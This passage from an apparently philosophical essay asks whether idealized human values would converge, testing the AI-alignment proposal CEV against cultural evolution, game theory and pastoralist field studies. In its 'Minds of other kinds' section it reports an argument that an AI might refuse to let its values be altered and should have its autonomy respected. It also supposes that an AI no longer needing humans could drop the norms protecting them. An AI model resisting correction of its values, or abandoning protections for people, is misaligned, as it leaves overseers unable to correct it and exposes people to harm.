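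The mechanism is competition between societies. Early farming villages that accepted a little more obedience could organize more work and raise larger armies than villages that kept the foragers' hostility to chiefs. They conquered their neighbours, or their neighbours copied them. People didn't have to adopt the new values for these advantages, and most held them sincerely. Morris explains forced labour in a similar way. Families with enough land preferred working it to earning wages, so rulers who wanted a pyramid often could not hire enough workers and used violence to get them. Factory wages later drew in millions of free workers, which made forced labour less necessary.

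Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, shows how strong a claim Morris makes. Morris argues that nearly every farming society will eventually adopt the same values, because communities that hold them are more likely to survive. His slogan is that "each age gets the thought it needs". Farming societies did develop similar hierarchies on separate continents, which is hard to explain by contact or chance. But his three averages, for foragers, farmers and fossil-fuel users, hide much variety, and he treats societies such as trading city-states as extreme cases. The order of events is also hard to interpret, since in Britain industry and the religious campaign against slavery grew up together and each could have helped the other.

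Richard Seaford, one of four commentators who replied in the same volume, objected that Morris assumes competition and the pursuit of efficiency drive all cultural evolution, and so presents the ideology of late capitalism as if it were natural. Pitetti reports that Morris dismissed the charge. Even if Seaford was wrong about Morris, his objection applies step 3 to scholars, whose own societies may influence which explanations they find plausible.

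The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, another of the four, criticized Morris's theory of values in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015). An objection she had already made to biological explanations of morality also bears on his theory. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she argued that such explanations pay too little attention to what she calls normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. A farmer who obeys his lord out of duty, for example, can ask whether he really owes obedience. Learning that obedient villages won more wars would tell him why his neighbours believe in the duty, but it would not answer his question.

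Korsgaard describes this capacity as a feature of the form of moral motivation, not merely of its content, and she believes that non-rational animals lack it. If she is right, people everywhere can question their norms, whatever those norms are, and this shared capacity limits how much step 3 can claim. But the farmer still has to decide what would count as an answer, and his upbringing may lead him to decide differently from someone raised elsewhere.

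### Free parameters

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring people's values close enough together, even if it brought them much closer. Their essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) comes from Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could change the long-run future. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good, and would act on it.

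Part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's answer concerns subjectivism, the view that what is right depends on people's own attitudes. A careful subjectivist might say that the better outcome is the one an idealized version of himself would prefer. People's idealized selves would then agree only if their ways of idealizing led to the same preferences. A single correct way of idealizing might ensure that, but people tend to become subjectivists because they doubt that morality has objective answers of this kind. Without a single correct way, people idealize however they prefer. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choices this leaves open "free parameters", like the adjustable numbers in an equation.

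Some free parameters are in the values themselves. Two people who both end up as classical utilitarians, wanting the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, still have to settle what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet. Outside utilitarianism, people also have to decide whether anything besides welfare matters and how to trade one good against another.

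Moorhouse and MacAskill include the mathematical form of any diminishing returns, which can change what a person chooses. Two people agree that only happy lives matter, but one values N lives at N and the other at √N. They must choose between a million lives for certain and an even chance of three million or none. The first expects 1.5 million from the gamble and takes it. The second values the certain option at 1,000 and the gamble at about 866, and refuses. More facts would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on all the facts.

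The procedure of reflection has other free parameters. A person whose preferences conflict has to decide whether and how to resolve the conflict. Someone also has to decide how to weigh intuitions against a theory's simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the process may depart from a person's present preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill thus reach something like step 3 without relying on any theory of culture. Cultural evolution adds a reason to expect these choices to be similar within a society and to differ between societies.

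They are not reassured by people's current agreement on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. These goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can all want them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both build hospitals. Given enough technology, the first might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second could find almost worthless. They also compare people today to walkers who set out from one spot and have gone only ten metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by five degrees are less than a metre apart at that point, but nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles.

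The comparison assumes that reflection is like walking in a fixed direction, with nothing to draw people back together, but whether anything does so is the point in dispute. The essay also sets a very demanding standard for agreement, because Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so that small differences in values could make each side lose most of what it wants. But CEV acts only where idealized wishes agree, and people who differ over the best possible experience could still agree on fighting malaria. Their argument is therefore strong against complete agreement but much weaker against a useful amount of it.

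Almost nobody may converge, humans may converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or many kinds of being may converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument makes the second possibility less plausible, because shared human preferences are too weak to settle so many choices. Widespread convergence would need something that draws any reflective being towards the same view, such as much better arguments for it. This matters for CEV because it depends on agreement among humans, and Yudkowsky relied on their common psychology to provide much of that agreement. Cultural inheritance makes that common starting point smaller.

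Moorhouse and MacAskill's discussion of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, reveals a gap in the numbered argument. They suspect that if there are such truths, most people would find them weird or even alien, and might not act on them or might avoid learning them. In that case people would fail to converge, but there would still be a privileged endpoint, because one set of values would be correct. Step 5 therefore has to rule out moral truths of this kind, or at least show that no society could have reason to think it had found them.

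Some people would not want to adopt the views they would reach through ideal reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find the idea confused, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealized self as an undesirable stranger. For many people, moral life may be closer to a contest for status, in which they earn esteem by displaying their group's virtues, than to what philosophers tend to assume, which is that people know they may be mistaken about morality and want to find out. If so, groups that admire people for changing their minds in response to arguments are unusual, and a procedure built around doing so reflects those groups' norms. But the pursuit of status may mainly affect what people profess, and their underlying wants may be largely inborn and similar. In that case, extrapolating from those wants would produce more agreement than extrapolating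 from what people say.

### Conditions or history

Morris's theory seems to support step 1 but counts against the conclusion. If values follow from how people get their energy, peoples who get it in the same way should end up with similar values wherever they began. If norms depend only on conditions, people placed in the same ideal conditions, such as those of CEV, should come to agree.

On this ecological reading of step 1, a people's norms depend only on its present conditions. On the historical reading, they also depend on the people's starting point and later history. The two fishing villages illustrate the historical reading, since the same lake can support either custom. The case against a privileged endpoint therefore needs path dependence or multiple equilibria, as well as evidence that norms are adaptations.

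Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two kinds of explanation for the recent spread of liberal values. The first is historical, since modern values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War. The second is economic, since wealthy post-industrial economies may favour liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies do better economically. If so, a different history with the same economy would probably have led to similar values.

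Peoples who farmed with ploughs, which take upper-body strength, tended to have more unequal roles for men and women than peoples who farmed with hoes, and some of the difference has lasted into the present. Farming conditions appear to have shaped the norm, which then persisted after those conditions changed.

Under the ecological reading, even if everyone agrees, what they agree on depends on the circumstances they are all in. Whoever extrapolates the fisher's values has to decide how he lives, for example whether he still depends on the lake or has everything he needs without working. If scarcity makes people guard what they have and abundance makes them generous, the two extrapolations will give different results, and everybody may agree within each one. Yudkowsky's conditions leave open how people make a living, so identifying a privileged endpoint would require showing that some way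 of living has the best claim to be ideal.

The historical reading also needs support. It shows how reflection could have several endpoints, but ideal conditions would undo some stable customs, such as that of the hunters stuck hunting hare. Differences are more likely to survive reflection where interests conflict or where a norm has changed what people want.

Growing up together could also produce agreement that nobody would call privileged. Suppose the two villages move to the same shore, neither custom works better there, and people slightly favour the more common one. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a custom that 70% of the newcomers brought with them then spreads to everyone. If the other village had been larger, its custom would have spread instead. Extrapolated wishes that cohered only because one village was larger would meet CEV's requirement, but people from the smaller village could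 fairly ask why the result should bind them.

### Different norms and different values

Peoples can follow different norms while sharing the same basic values. Leibo and colleagues point out that some cultures regard fairness as equal division, others as giving according to need, rewarding effort or respecting rank. Each rule might suit a different problem. For example, equal sharing suits a catch that depends on luck, while rewarding effort suits one that depends on hard work. Similarly, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

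One could test whether two villages with different rules share a value by asking each what rule it would want if it lived as the other does. If each would choose the other's rule in those circumstances, they share a value and apply it to different facts. A villager might instead reply, "If I had grown up there I would believe in keeping my own catch, and I would be wrong." He is predicting what he would believe without endorsing it, which suggests that the villages' values differ.

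Two peoples can share a norm for different reasons. Two villages might both divide the catch equally, one because its people think everyone has an equal claim and the other because unequal shares cause fights. If a new method of enforcement ended the fights, the second village might abandon equal division. The number of norms that two peoples now share or differ on is therefore a poor guide to how far apart they would be after reflection.

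### Origins and justification

An argument that judges norms by their origins may commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Steps 1 to 4 do not commit it, because they make a causal claim that where people start and how they reason affect where they end up. That claim could be true even if one people's values were correct.

The move to step 5 is the risky one. Everyone learns arithmetic from particular teachers in a particular place, but that is no reason to think that all systems of arithmetic are equally good. Showing that people invented something also doesn't show that it is unreal. Korsgaard made this point in a 1992 lecture, which appears in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), about Bernard Mandeville's ironic claim that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She asked what the problem would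 be if they had.

So step 5 needs its own argument. It could be a debunking argument, which holds that the processes that gave us our moral beliefs have nothing to do with whether those beliefs are true. It could also be an argument from symmetry. Each people's endpoint is best by that people's inherited standards, and we could prefer one only by using standards we inherited too. The symmetry argument suggests that no people could demonstrate to all the others that its endpoint is correct, but it does not show that none is correct.

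The symmetry is incomplete, because an outlook can fail by its own standard. Fred's plan to kill Steve, for instance, went against his own belief about hatred. Similarly, a people that defends upper-class rule by saying that the poor prefer it would have to give up that defence on learning that the poor do not. Idealization can therefore rule out some outlooks by their own standards, and the symmetry argument applies only to those that remain.

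### What defenders of CEV can grant

Yudkowsky had already accepted much of this, including path dependence within a single person and the possibility of several stable results. A defender of CEV can also grant that people's standards of reflection are human and inherited, because the proposal relies on each person's own standards and does not require aliens to agree.

CEV allows for disagreement after reflection. If small differences in the order of Fred's experiences led him to quite different values, his extrapolation would have a large spread, and CEV would give it little weight. If owners and crews reached firm but opposite conclusions, their wishes about shares would not cohere. A defender of CEV can accept both outcomes on many questions.

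Defenders of CEV cannot as easily concede that almost nothing would cohere, because CEV would then have little to act on. They also cannot easily concede that the result depends mainly on how long the extrapolation runs, what surroundings it assumes, and how it weighs one person's firm conviction against another's mild preference. The designers of the procedure have to settle these matters before anyone's idealized wishes are available, so if their choices greatly changed the outcome, they would have a large part in deciding what humankind is supposed to want.

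## The case for convergence on cooperation and impartiality

People everywhere have to bring up children, share food, settle quarrels and deal with cheats, and only some ways of doing these things work. Societies with separate histories may therefore develop similar norms, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. People who reflected on these norms could then recognize their common purpose, and might ask why only their own group should benefit.

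Convergence on impartial norms needs a separate argument from convergence on cooperation, because people can cooperate without being impartial. Thieves in a gang, for example, can cooperate faithfully with each other without caring at all about the people they rob.

### Seven problems of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, a theory they call *morality as cooperation*. They take their idea of cooperation from game theory. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, but in other games both players can gain, and cooperating means acting so that they do. Human ancestors lived in social groups for some 50 million years, and for the last two million they were hunter-gatherers who collaborated closely. Curry and colleagues think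 that natural selection gave them instincts for solving these problems of cooperation, and that people later added rules and institutions.

People face several kinds of problem, so Curry and colleagues expect several kinds of morality. They derive seven from game theory and evolutionary biology:

| Problem | Solution | Moral value | What people condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry copies of the same genes and need help | Care for children and other kin, avoid inbreeding | Family values | Neglecting kin |
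| Everyone would gain by acting together, but nobody is sure what the others will do | Form friendships and teams, follow local conventions, favour one's own group | Group loyalty | Betraying the group |
| Either side of an exchange could take the benefit and give nothing back | Return favours, show gratitude, make amends, take revenge | Reciprocity | Free-riding |
| Rivals want the same thing, and a fight would hurt both | Display strength, skill and courage, so that the contest ends without a ruinous fight | Bravery | Cowardice |
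| A weaker rival faces a stronger one | Defer to the stronger or higher-ranking | Respect | Disrespect |
| Rivals want something they could divide | Share it, take turns, compromise | Fairness | Unfairness |
| One rival already holds the thing in dispute | Leave it with the holder | Property rights | Theft |

Curry and colleagues predict that people in every society regard these solutions as good, and they report supporting evidence from the records of 60 societies. Curry calls the list a "Periodic Table of Ethics" in *Morality as Cooperation*. The comparison suits the argument for convergence because it implies that very different moral systems can be combinations of the same few elements.

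It also shows how much the list leaves open. Suppose two herders want a pasture worth 10 to either of them, and each would lose 8 through injuries if they fought. If each wins half the time, each can expect 5 − 8, or −3, from fighting. They can avoid this by splitting the pasture, by leaving it to whoever arrived first, or by letting the stronger man have it. All three rules are cooperative because they spare the pair a combined loss of 16. Splitting gives each herder 5 every time, and the rule of first arrival gives each 5 on average if they are equally often first. Deference gives the stronger man 10 and the weaker man nothing every time. Curry and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, which is that people can settle a dispute by dividing things in proportion to their bargaining power, but this yields equal shares only when they are equally powerful. Two societies could therefore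 accept every value on the list and still disagree about who gets the pasture.

Values on the list can also conflict. Curry and colleagues expect people to condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. The theory therefore somewhat favours wider cooperation, because loyalty to a small group should give way when it harms a larger one. But it isn't clear how to measure which form is larger. A parent choosing between buying medicine for one child and paying towards the village well might get different answers depending on whether they count the people who benefit or compare how much each one benefits.

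Many rules have no obvious connection with cooperation. To illustrate how many rules people live by, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, cite a study of Madagascar that listed more than 600 prohibitions and prescriptions, including 94 about animals and 57 for pregnancy. Some of these may help people coordinate or mark who belongs to the group, but showing this would take evidence about each one.

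Another difficulty comes from models of punishment, in which people can enforce a rule that benefits nobody, such as throwing a fifth of the catch back into the lake. If punishment can sustain any norm, a norm's usefulness does not explain why people have it. Singh and colleagues think these models leave out the important fact that people usually enforce rules to benefit themselves, so the fish rule would have few willing enforcers. Singh and colleagues also describe people who make rules knowing what they are for. After a quarrel over a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs announced that nobody could borrow a horse without asking, and that anyone who tried to keep one would be whipped.

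Their theory of self-interested enforcement gives more reason to expect useful norms, but it also predicts that rules will favour whoever can best enforce them. They give the example of the Kachin of highland Burma. In Kachin networks where villages regarded one another as equals, people owed their headmen no tribute, and the compensation for an offence did not depend on anyone's rank. In networks with a ruling chief, villagers who were not his relatives had to give him a hind limb of every four-footed animal they killed, and offences against high-ranking people required more compensation. Both systems let people live together under rules, so the theory supports convergence on impartial rules mainly among people of roughly equal power.

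### Moral beliefs as maps

If norms spread because they helped people cooperate, one might doubt that any moral belief is true. Some philosophers use the evolutionary origin of morality to support *error theory*, the view that people make moral claims to state facts, but those claims are never true. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, treat complete error and complete vindication as two ends of a continuum. Scientists who examine an everyday way of thinking may find that it is partly right.

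Sterelny and Fraser propose that moral facts concern cooperation, including which circumstances and customs help people to cooperate and which get in the way. True moral beliefs are then what they call a "fuel for success", since such beliefs can guide people through many kinds of social situation. A fisher who only copies his father may share what he catches from the boat but not know what to do with fish from a new kind of trap. If he understands that hiding food destroys the trust that sharing depends on, he can work out that he should share these fish too.

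This weakens the debunking argument, because the process that gave people their moral beliefs would have depended partly on whether those beliefs were true. Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication. They describe moral thinking as a mosaic shaped by several influences, of which selection for true beliefs was only one.

Even if they are right, facts about cooperation can vary from place to place. "Owners deserve more" could be a good guide in one fishing village and a bad one in another, so people who knew more might converge only on a rule that depends on local conditions. Among people who live by raiding their neighbours, the belief that cowardice is wrong may also accurately reflect what holds the raiding party together. But that accuracy gives the neighbours no reason to welcome the belief, or the raiders any reason to care about the neighbours.

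### A shared psychology

Yudkowsky expected coherence partly because humans share the same basic emotions. Cooperation could explain why some of these emotions are moral.

One mechanism is partner choice, in which people prefer to work with those who treat them well. Suppose two people can catch 10 fish together in a day, and one of them always insists on 7. If others refuse to work with him nine days out of ten, he has 7 fish after ten days, while a man who takes 5 and always finds a partner has 50. Nobody has to punish the greedy man, because his partners can easily look for someone better. Baumard, André and Sperber trace the human sense of fairness to this kind of choice. But the mechanism depends on people having alternatives, so the owner of the only boat could insist on 7 and still find a crew.

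Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, emphasize a related mechanism that also works between people who can't choose their partners. They build on the economist Robert Frank's idea that moral feelings help people commit to acting against their immediate interest.

The *trust game* shows how honesty can leave a person better off. One player has 5 coins and can keep them or hand them over, in which case they triple to 15. The other player can then return 8 or keep everything. A player who cares only about money would keep all 15, so a sensible partner hands over nothing and the second player gets nothing. If the second player has a conscience that would make him return the 8, and his partner knows it, the partner hands over the coins and the second player ends up with 7. His conscience costs him 8 coins when he obeys it, but without it he would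 have received nothing. This works even if the two are unrelated and never meet again, but only if others can tell who has a conscience.

Anger can benefit people in the same way. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 10 coins, and the other can accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts a single coin, but one who is expected to refuse anything below 4 is likely to be offered 4. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out, however, that this commitment to refusing low offers only gets the responder a larger share of a fixed sum. They also say that commitments can evolve even when they harm the common good, and they expect human nature to include a taste for revenge as well as a concern for sincerity. A shared psychology of this kind gives people a common starting point, but some of the traits they share cause conflict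 between them.

Some writers on AI alignment would nevertheless make this psychology the definition of human values, in place of CEV or as a basis for it. An AI would learn which preferences evolution has given nearly everyone. The result would be a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It would put human survival above extinction and fair treatment above cheating, but it might not settle how much freedom people should give up for social order. Such gaps would be an advantage, because the AI would not claim agreement where there is none.

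Evolved preferences can also be badly suited to present conditions. A liking for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, but now makes many people ill. In such cases, supporters of the proposal would ask what people want after reflecting on the preference. They would have to ask the same about distrust of strangers, if that is also inherited. So the proposal leaves less for idealization to do, but still relies on reflection to get from evolved loyalties to impartial concern.

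### Giving reasons to others

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known account of how reasoning could lead people to impartiality in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). A hunter in a small group who wants the best part of an antelope will not persuade the others by saying that he should have it because he is who he is, since everyone else could say the same. He has to give a reason they could accept, such as that he killed the animal or that his children are hungry. But that reason also supports anyone else who kills an antelope or has hungry children. Singer therefore argues that having to justify themselves to each other leads people towards rules that don't depend on who benefits.

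The same reasoning can then be applied to the group. If "because I am who I am" is no reason for a larger share, people may wonder whether "because we are who we are" is any better. They may have begun reasoning only to settle quarrels at home, but nothing in the activity tells them to stop at the village boundary. On this account the circle of people who count can widen from family to tribe to humanity, and then to other animals. (The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued, from the spread of liberal values over the centuries, that people are in fact coming to see moral truths.)

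A defender of CEV can use this. In ordinary life people mostly justify themselves to those whose help or approval they need, so raiders seldom have to explain a raid to its victims. Idealized people who had "grown up farther together" would have to explain themselves to everyone. Akdeniz and van Veelen mention a habit of mind that might help, hypothetical reciprocity, in which people care whether someone *would* have done the same for them, even if the occasion never arose. A herder can ask this about a stranger from another people as easily as about his neighbour.

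Still, reasons that apply to everyone need not be impartial in content. "Everyone should put their own people first" mentions nobody in particular. A Turkana herder who believes it can consistently accept that a Samburu herder should put the Samburu first. Giving his reasons to others hasn't led him to weigh their interests equally with those of his own people.

Whether he can be moved further depends on why he accepts the rule. He might think that everyone does best when people look after their own, as children do best when their own parents look after them. That is an impartial defence of partial conduct, and he would have to give it up if he learned that the rule left outsiders much worse off. Alternatively, he might think that being one of his people matters in itself. Under Singer's argument, he must then explain why it matters when being *himself* does not. He can reply that he owes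 things to people with whom he shares a history, and that a shared history is a relationship, while merely being himself is not. Philosophers who reject impartial ethics often say something like this after much reflection. The argument from giving reasons rules out arbitrary favouritism, but philosophers still dispute whether loyalty is arbitrary.

### Minds of other kinds

Some people extend the case beyond humans. In the boldest version, a sizeable share of all possible minds, humans included, would reach roughly the same values after enough reflection. Supporters point out that people often adopt views that they could have given their earlier selves persuasive reasons to hold, and that they give extra weight to the opinions of those who have thought long and hard about a question. This suggests that reflection moves people in a consistent direction, at least when their backgrounds are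 similar. But some of this agreement could come from conformity, in which case it would tell us little about whether societies that had never been in contact would converge.

Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) describes two ways in which an AI might come to share human values without anyone forcing it to. If objective moral truths exist, an AI could discover them as it could a mathematical proof. If they don't, some norms may still be stable strategies that any intelligent social being would need to cooperate and survive. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, which any social species is likely to adopt because a group without it would probably die out.

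Her example works well for a norm against killing within the group, but that norm doesn't protect anyone outside it. She also assumes that the agents live in a society where cooperation continues to benefit everyone. An AI that no longer needed humans would lose this reason for keeping norms that protect them.

Societies may also agree on such norms without sharing ultimate aims, just as they can agree that health and wealth are valuable. One society might care above all about building stone towers and another about breeding white cattle. Both could forbid theft and murder and still disagree over what to do with a piece of land.

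Sekatskaya also considers why an agent able to rewrite its own mind would keep its moral sense. She imagines a pill that would stop people caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, because they can see what they would do after taking it. An AI that regarded humane values as its own might refuse to delete them for the same reason. She adds that the AI must be a free agent and that humans must respect its autonomy in return.

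This is a good argument that people's existing values are stable, but it applies to partial values too. A man devoted to his clan might refuse a pill that would make him care about strangers' children as much as his own, because he can see that he would then sometimes let his own go hungry. If reflection changes people only in ways they would welcome beforehand, he may never become impartial. People's attachment to their values would therefore protect shared values after convergence, but it can also prevent convergence.

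### Loyalty and hostility

The main objection to the case comes from cultural evolution itself. If cooperative norms spread because they helped groups defeat other groups, the same competition may also have favoured hostility to outsiders. In 2007, Choi and Bowles modelled this combination of sacrifice for one's own group and hostility to others, which they called *parochial altruism*.

Hostility to outsiders and willingness to sacrifice for one's own group could spread together even if neither would spread alone. Suppose a village loses 6 in every raid and gains pasture worth 10 if the raid succeeds. A village whose members won't take risks for one another wins half its raids, so a raid gains it 5 − 6, or −1, on average. A village whose members do take such risks wins eight raids in ten and gains 8 − 6, or 2. Hostility therefore benefits only villages whose members make sacrifices for one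 another. In a peaceful region, those sacrifices leave the people who make them worse off and win the village no pasture, but where raids are frequent, they help the village grow by taking land from its neighbours. Loyalty to one's group, which looks like the beginning of morality, may therefore have spread because of war.

Handley and Mathew tested a closely related idea among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They considered two possible norms, one that forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm and one that forbids stealing only from relatives. A group with the wider norm loses fewer animals to theft among its own members, so competition between groups should extend cooperation to people who share a culture, but not beyond them.

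Handley and Mathew measured how much each pair of groups differed in culture by asking 759 people about the norms of pastoral life. Nearly all of them also heard 16 short stories and judged whether what the character did was right or wrong. In 12 of the stories, the character could help a stranger, for example by sharing a well. In the other four, the character could harm one, for example by stealing livestock. Each participant heard about only one kind of stranger, such as members of the character's own clan, another clan of the same ethnic group, or a different ethnic group. Another 34 Rendille heard only stories in which the stranger was a Samburu.

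People approved of cooperation less often when the stranger's group was more culturally different from their own. In the fitted model, an increase in cultural F<sub>ST</sub> from 0.05 to 0.15 multiplied the odds of approval by about 0.13, which would lower an 85% chance of approval to about 43%. Geographical distance had no significant effect once cultural difference was in the model. When Handley and Mathew repeated the analysis with separate measures for five kinds of norm, differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best. The only other significant effect came from differences in customs that mark group membership.

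These results fit the theory, but the design can't show that competition between groups produced them. Cultural difference and distance had a correlation of 0.93, which makes their effects hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that raiding norms were less correlated with distance, at 0.63, and were still the best predictor. The study also had few distinct levels of cultural difference. Participants who heard about a stranger from another, unnamed people were all assigned the same figure, an average over all six pairs of peoples. The data therefore show clearly that cooperation falls at the boundary between peoples, but they are weaker evidence of how it changes as cultural difference increases further.

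Handley and Mathew's best evidence that the boundary is more than a misunderstanding is that Turkana herders raid other peoples despite knowing how deadly raiding is. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Elders try from time to time to negotiate peace, yet Turkana norms still encourage raids on other peoples while deterring raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew argue that if norms followed what individuals recognized as beneficial, people would have extended the ban on raiding to their neighbours. Another possible explanation is that no one can enforce a ban on both sides, and a people that stopped raiding alone would still lose its cattle. In that case, more contact and a common court might end the raids, and so would idealization. But if people have come to admire raiding for its own sake, knowing how much harm it does may not be enough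 to end it.

### Cooperation beyond the group

Defenders of convergence can reply that group boundaries can change. The Borana were the most willing of the four peoples in the study to cooperate with outsiders. Handley and Mathew suggest that this may be due to Islam, which emphasizes giving more generally, so the Borana may see themselves as part of a much larger religious community. Stories about sharing relief food with a hungry woman or helping an injured man reach a hospital drew the most cooperation, and approval in these stories fell least as cultural difference grew. The strangers in them were especially vulnerable, which could have aroused sympathy regardless of their group. The norms may instead have come from the Kenyan state, which provides such services to all four peoples.

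Larger groups can thus bring former enemies under the same norms. A religion or an empire can win converts or territory by uniting many peoples, and this may bring cooperation to a very large scale. But selection between groups requires at least two groups, and humanity as a whole has no rival human group, so this process can't explain how cooperation would extend to everyone. It could even work against that extension if the largest groups hold together by opposing one another.

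Norms can also spread peacefully, because people adopt the rules of neighbours who are doing well. Singh and colleagues accept that this happens and that some practices spread because they benefit whole groups. But the rules people copy may have made their neighbours good at fighting, or rich at someone else's expense. Whether copying these rules extends moral concern to more people depends on what made the neighbours successful.

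Outsiders can be useful partners, too. The Rendille are fewer and militarily weaker than the Samburu and depend on their friendship. Rendille participants endorsed cooperation with Samburu strangers more often than with strangers from another Rendille clan, although other Rendille are much closer to them in culture. Handley and Mathew suggest that deliberation among elders may have shaped these norms. The case shows that cultural difference doesn't determine the limits of cooperation, and that people can design friendlier norms when they have a reason to, which here is the strength of the Samburu.

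Trade gives people similar reasons to be fair to outsiders, and partner choice rewards those who are honest with them. Yet the story that drew the least cooperation in the Kenyan study was about exchange, and involved trusting a stranger to sell one's cow in town and bring back the money. Handley and Mathew think this kind of trust needs the support of repeated dealings. Markets, courts and reputations can provide that support, and people who had grown up farther together would have more of it. But all of these benefits depend on what the other person can offer, so a trader who has a reason to keep his word to a buyer has no comparable reason to help someone too poor to buy.

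The argument from shared problems to cooperation is therefore fairly strong. People who need one another have good reason to agree on norms against killing, stealing and cheating, and the wish to justify themselves gives them some reason to apply those norms consistently. They have similar reasons to extend the norms to outsiders who can help them, harm them or choose other partners. None of the evolutionary mechanisms establishes impartiality, because an impartial norm gives full weight even to people who can do none of these things. Singer's argument supports impartiality, but only for people who come to believe that someone's belonging to their group is not in itself a reason to care more about that person.

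Agreement on the cooperative norms could give CEV a good deal to act on, but it would not settle every decision that affects outsiders. Suppose a village could build a dam that would benefit 100 villagers by 3 units each and harm 200 people downstream by 2 units each. The total gain is 300 and the total loss is 400, so villagers who count everyone equally will not build it. Villagers will build it if they give the people downstream less than three-quarters of the weight they give one another. The two groups of villagers might disagree about the dam even though both condemn murder, keep their promises and share their food.

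## The case for shared limits and several acceptable moralities

The two groups of villagers disagree about the dam but share many other norms. Some philosophers think that moral systems in general are like this. On their view, morality serves certain functions, such as helping people live together, and a system that could not serve them would be unacceptable anywhere. This requirement rules out many moralities, but more than one can meet it.

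A test can exclude nearly every possible morality without selecting one, although excluding and selecting are easy to confuse. The village with ten independent rules has 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose no group could live together tolerably unless it settled six of the ten rules in a particular way. That requirement excludes 1,008 combinations, more than 98%, and leaves 16. People from the 16 remaining kinds of village would agree on six rules but could disagree about the other four, however long they reflected, and those four might include every rule they actually quarrel about.

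How much idealized people would agree on therefore depends on where the limits lie. The philosophers David Wong, Philip Kitcher, and Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell all draw on evolutionary research but put the limits in different places.

### Wong's pluralistic relativism

In *Natural Moralities*, David Wong defends *pluralistic relativism*, the view that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and human circumstances limit which moralities can be true. He does not think that whatever a society believes is right for that society, because its morality can fall outside these limits. Machuca explains in a review that Wong calls a morality "true" when it meets central human needs and does what moralities are for, rather than when it matches moral facts.

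Wong begins with what he calls moral ambivalence, in which someone disagrees with another person about a serious moral question, sees that the other person is being reasonable, and becomes less confident that only one of them can be right. He thinks such people usually hold the same values but rank them differently. To explain why, he draws on psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology, and concludes that morality functions both to sustain cooperation and to help individuals flourish. Curry's theory is about cooperation alone.

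Wong derives several limits from these functions. Natural selection gave people strong selfish motives as well as altruistic ones. A morality that relied on pure altruism would fail, so every adequate morality needs a norm of returning good for good. To flourish, people also need what Wong calls effective agency, the ability to set priorities among their aims and act on them. This ability requires self-esteem and a stable sense of identity, which children develop through the people who raise them. An adequate morality must therefore support families and similar ties, and it cannot require people to be impersonal all the time. Reasonable people will also continue to disagree, so an adequate morality must include some commitment to living peacefully with those who hold a rival one.

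Wong's main example of what remains open is the contrast between moralities centred on relationships and community, such as the Confucian tradition, and those centred on personal autonomy and rights. Suppose a woman is offered work in a distant city while her parents are frail. Both moralities give weight to her parents and to her plans, but they may differ over which comes first. The contrast is not absolute. Wong argues that liberals need strong communities to raise people capable of using their freedom, and that families need individual rights as well as a common good. He complicates the contrast further in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023).

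A believer in one true morality can reply that a single principle often has different results in different places. "See that the old have support" might require the woman to stay if parents in her society depend on their children, but allow her to go if the state pays pensions. Wong answers that moralities also contain *local criteria*, which are priorities among values that a group could have set differently. The right explanation may vary from case to case. Circumstances explain the difference if people from both traditions would give the same advice once they imagined the same pensions and the same parents.

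In a review of *Natural Moralities*, Christopher Gowans doubts that moral ambivalence is common. He thinks many people will call an opponent reasonable, but few of them conclude that their own view may not be uniquely correct. He doesn't think this defeats the book's argument. Its central claim is that facts about human nature limit which moralities could serve morality's functions without narrowing them to one, and this could be true even if nobody felt ambivalent.

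Gowans finds a harder problem in Wong's view that a group's norms settle what the limits leave open. He imagines a few Confucian families in the largely individualistic United States. Some of their values would be mistaken by American norms but correct by Confucian norms, and the families belong to both groups. Many other people also belong to several groups whose values conflict. If each person's mixture of memberships determined what was true for that person, Wong's theory would come close to making morality a matter of individual opinion, which Wong wants to avoid. Extrapolating the families' wishes would raise a similar difficulty, because the result could depend on which of their groups they "grew up farther" with.

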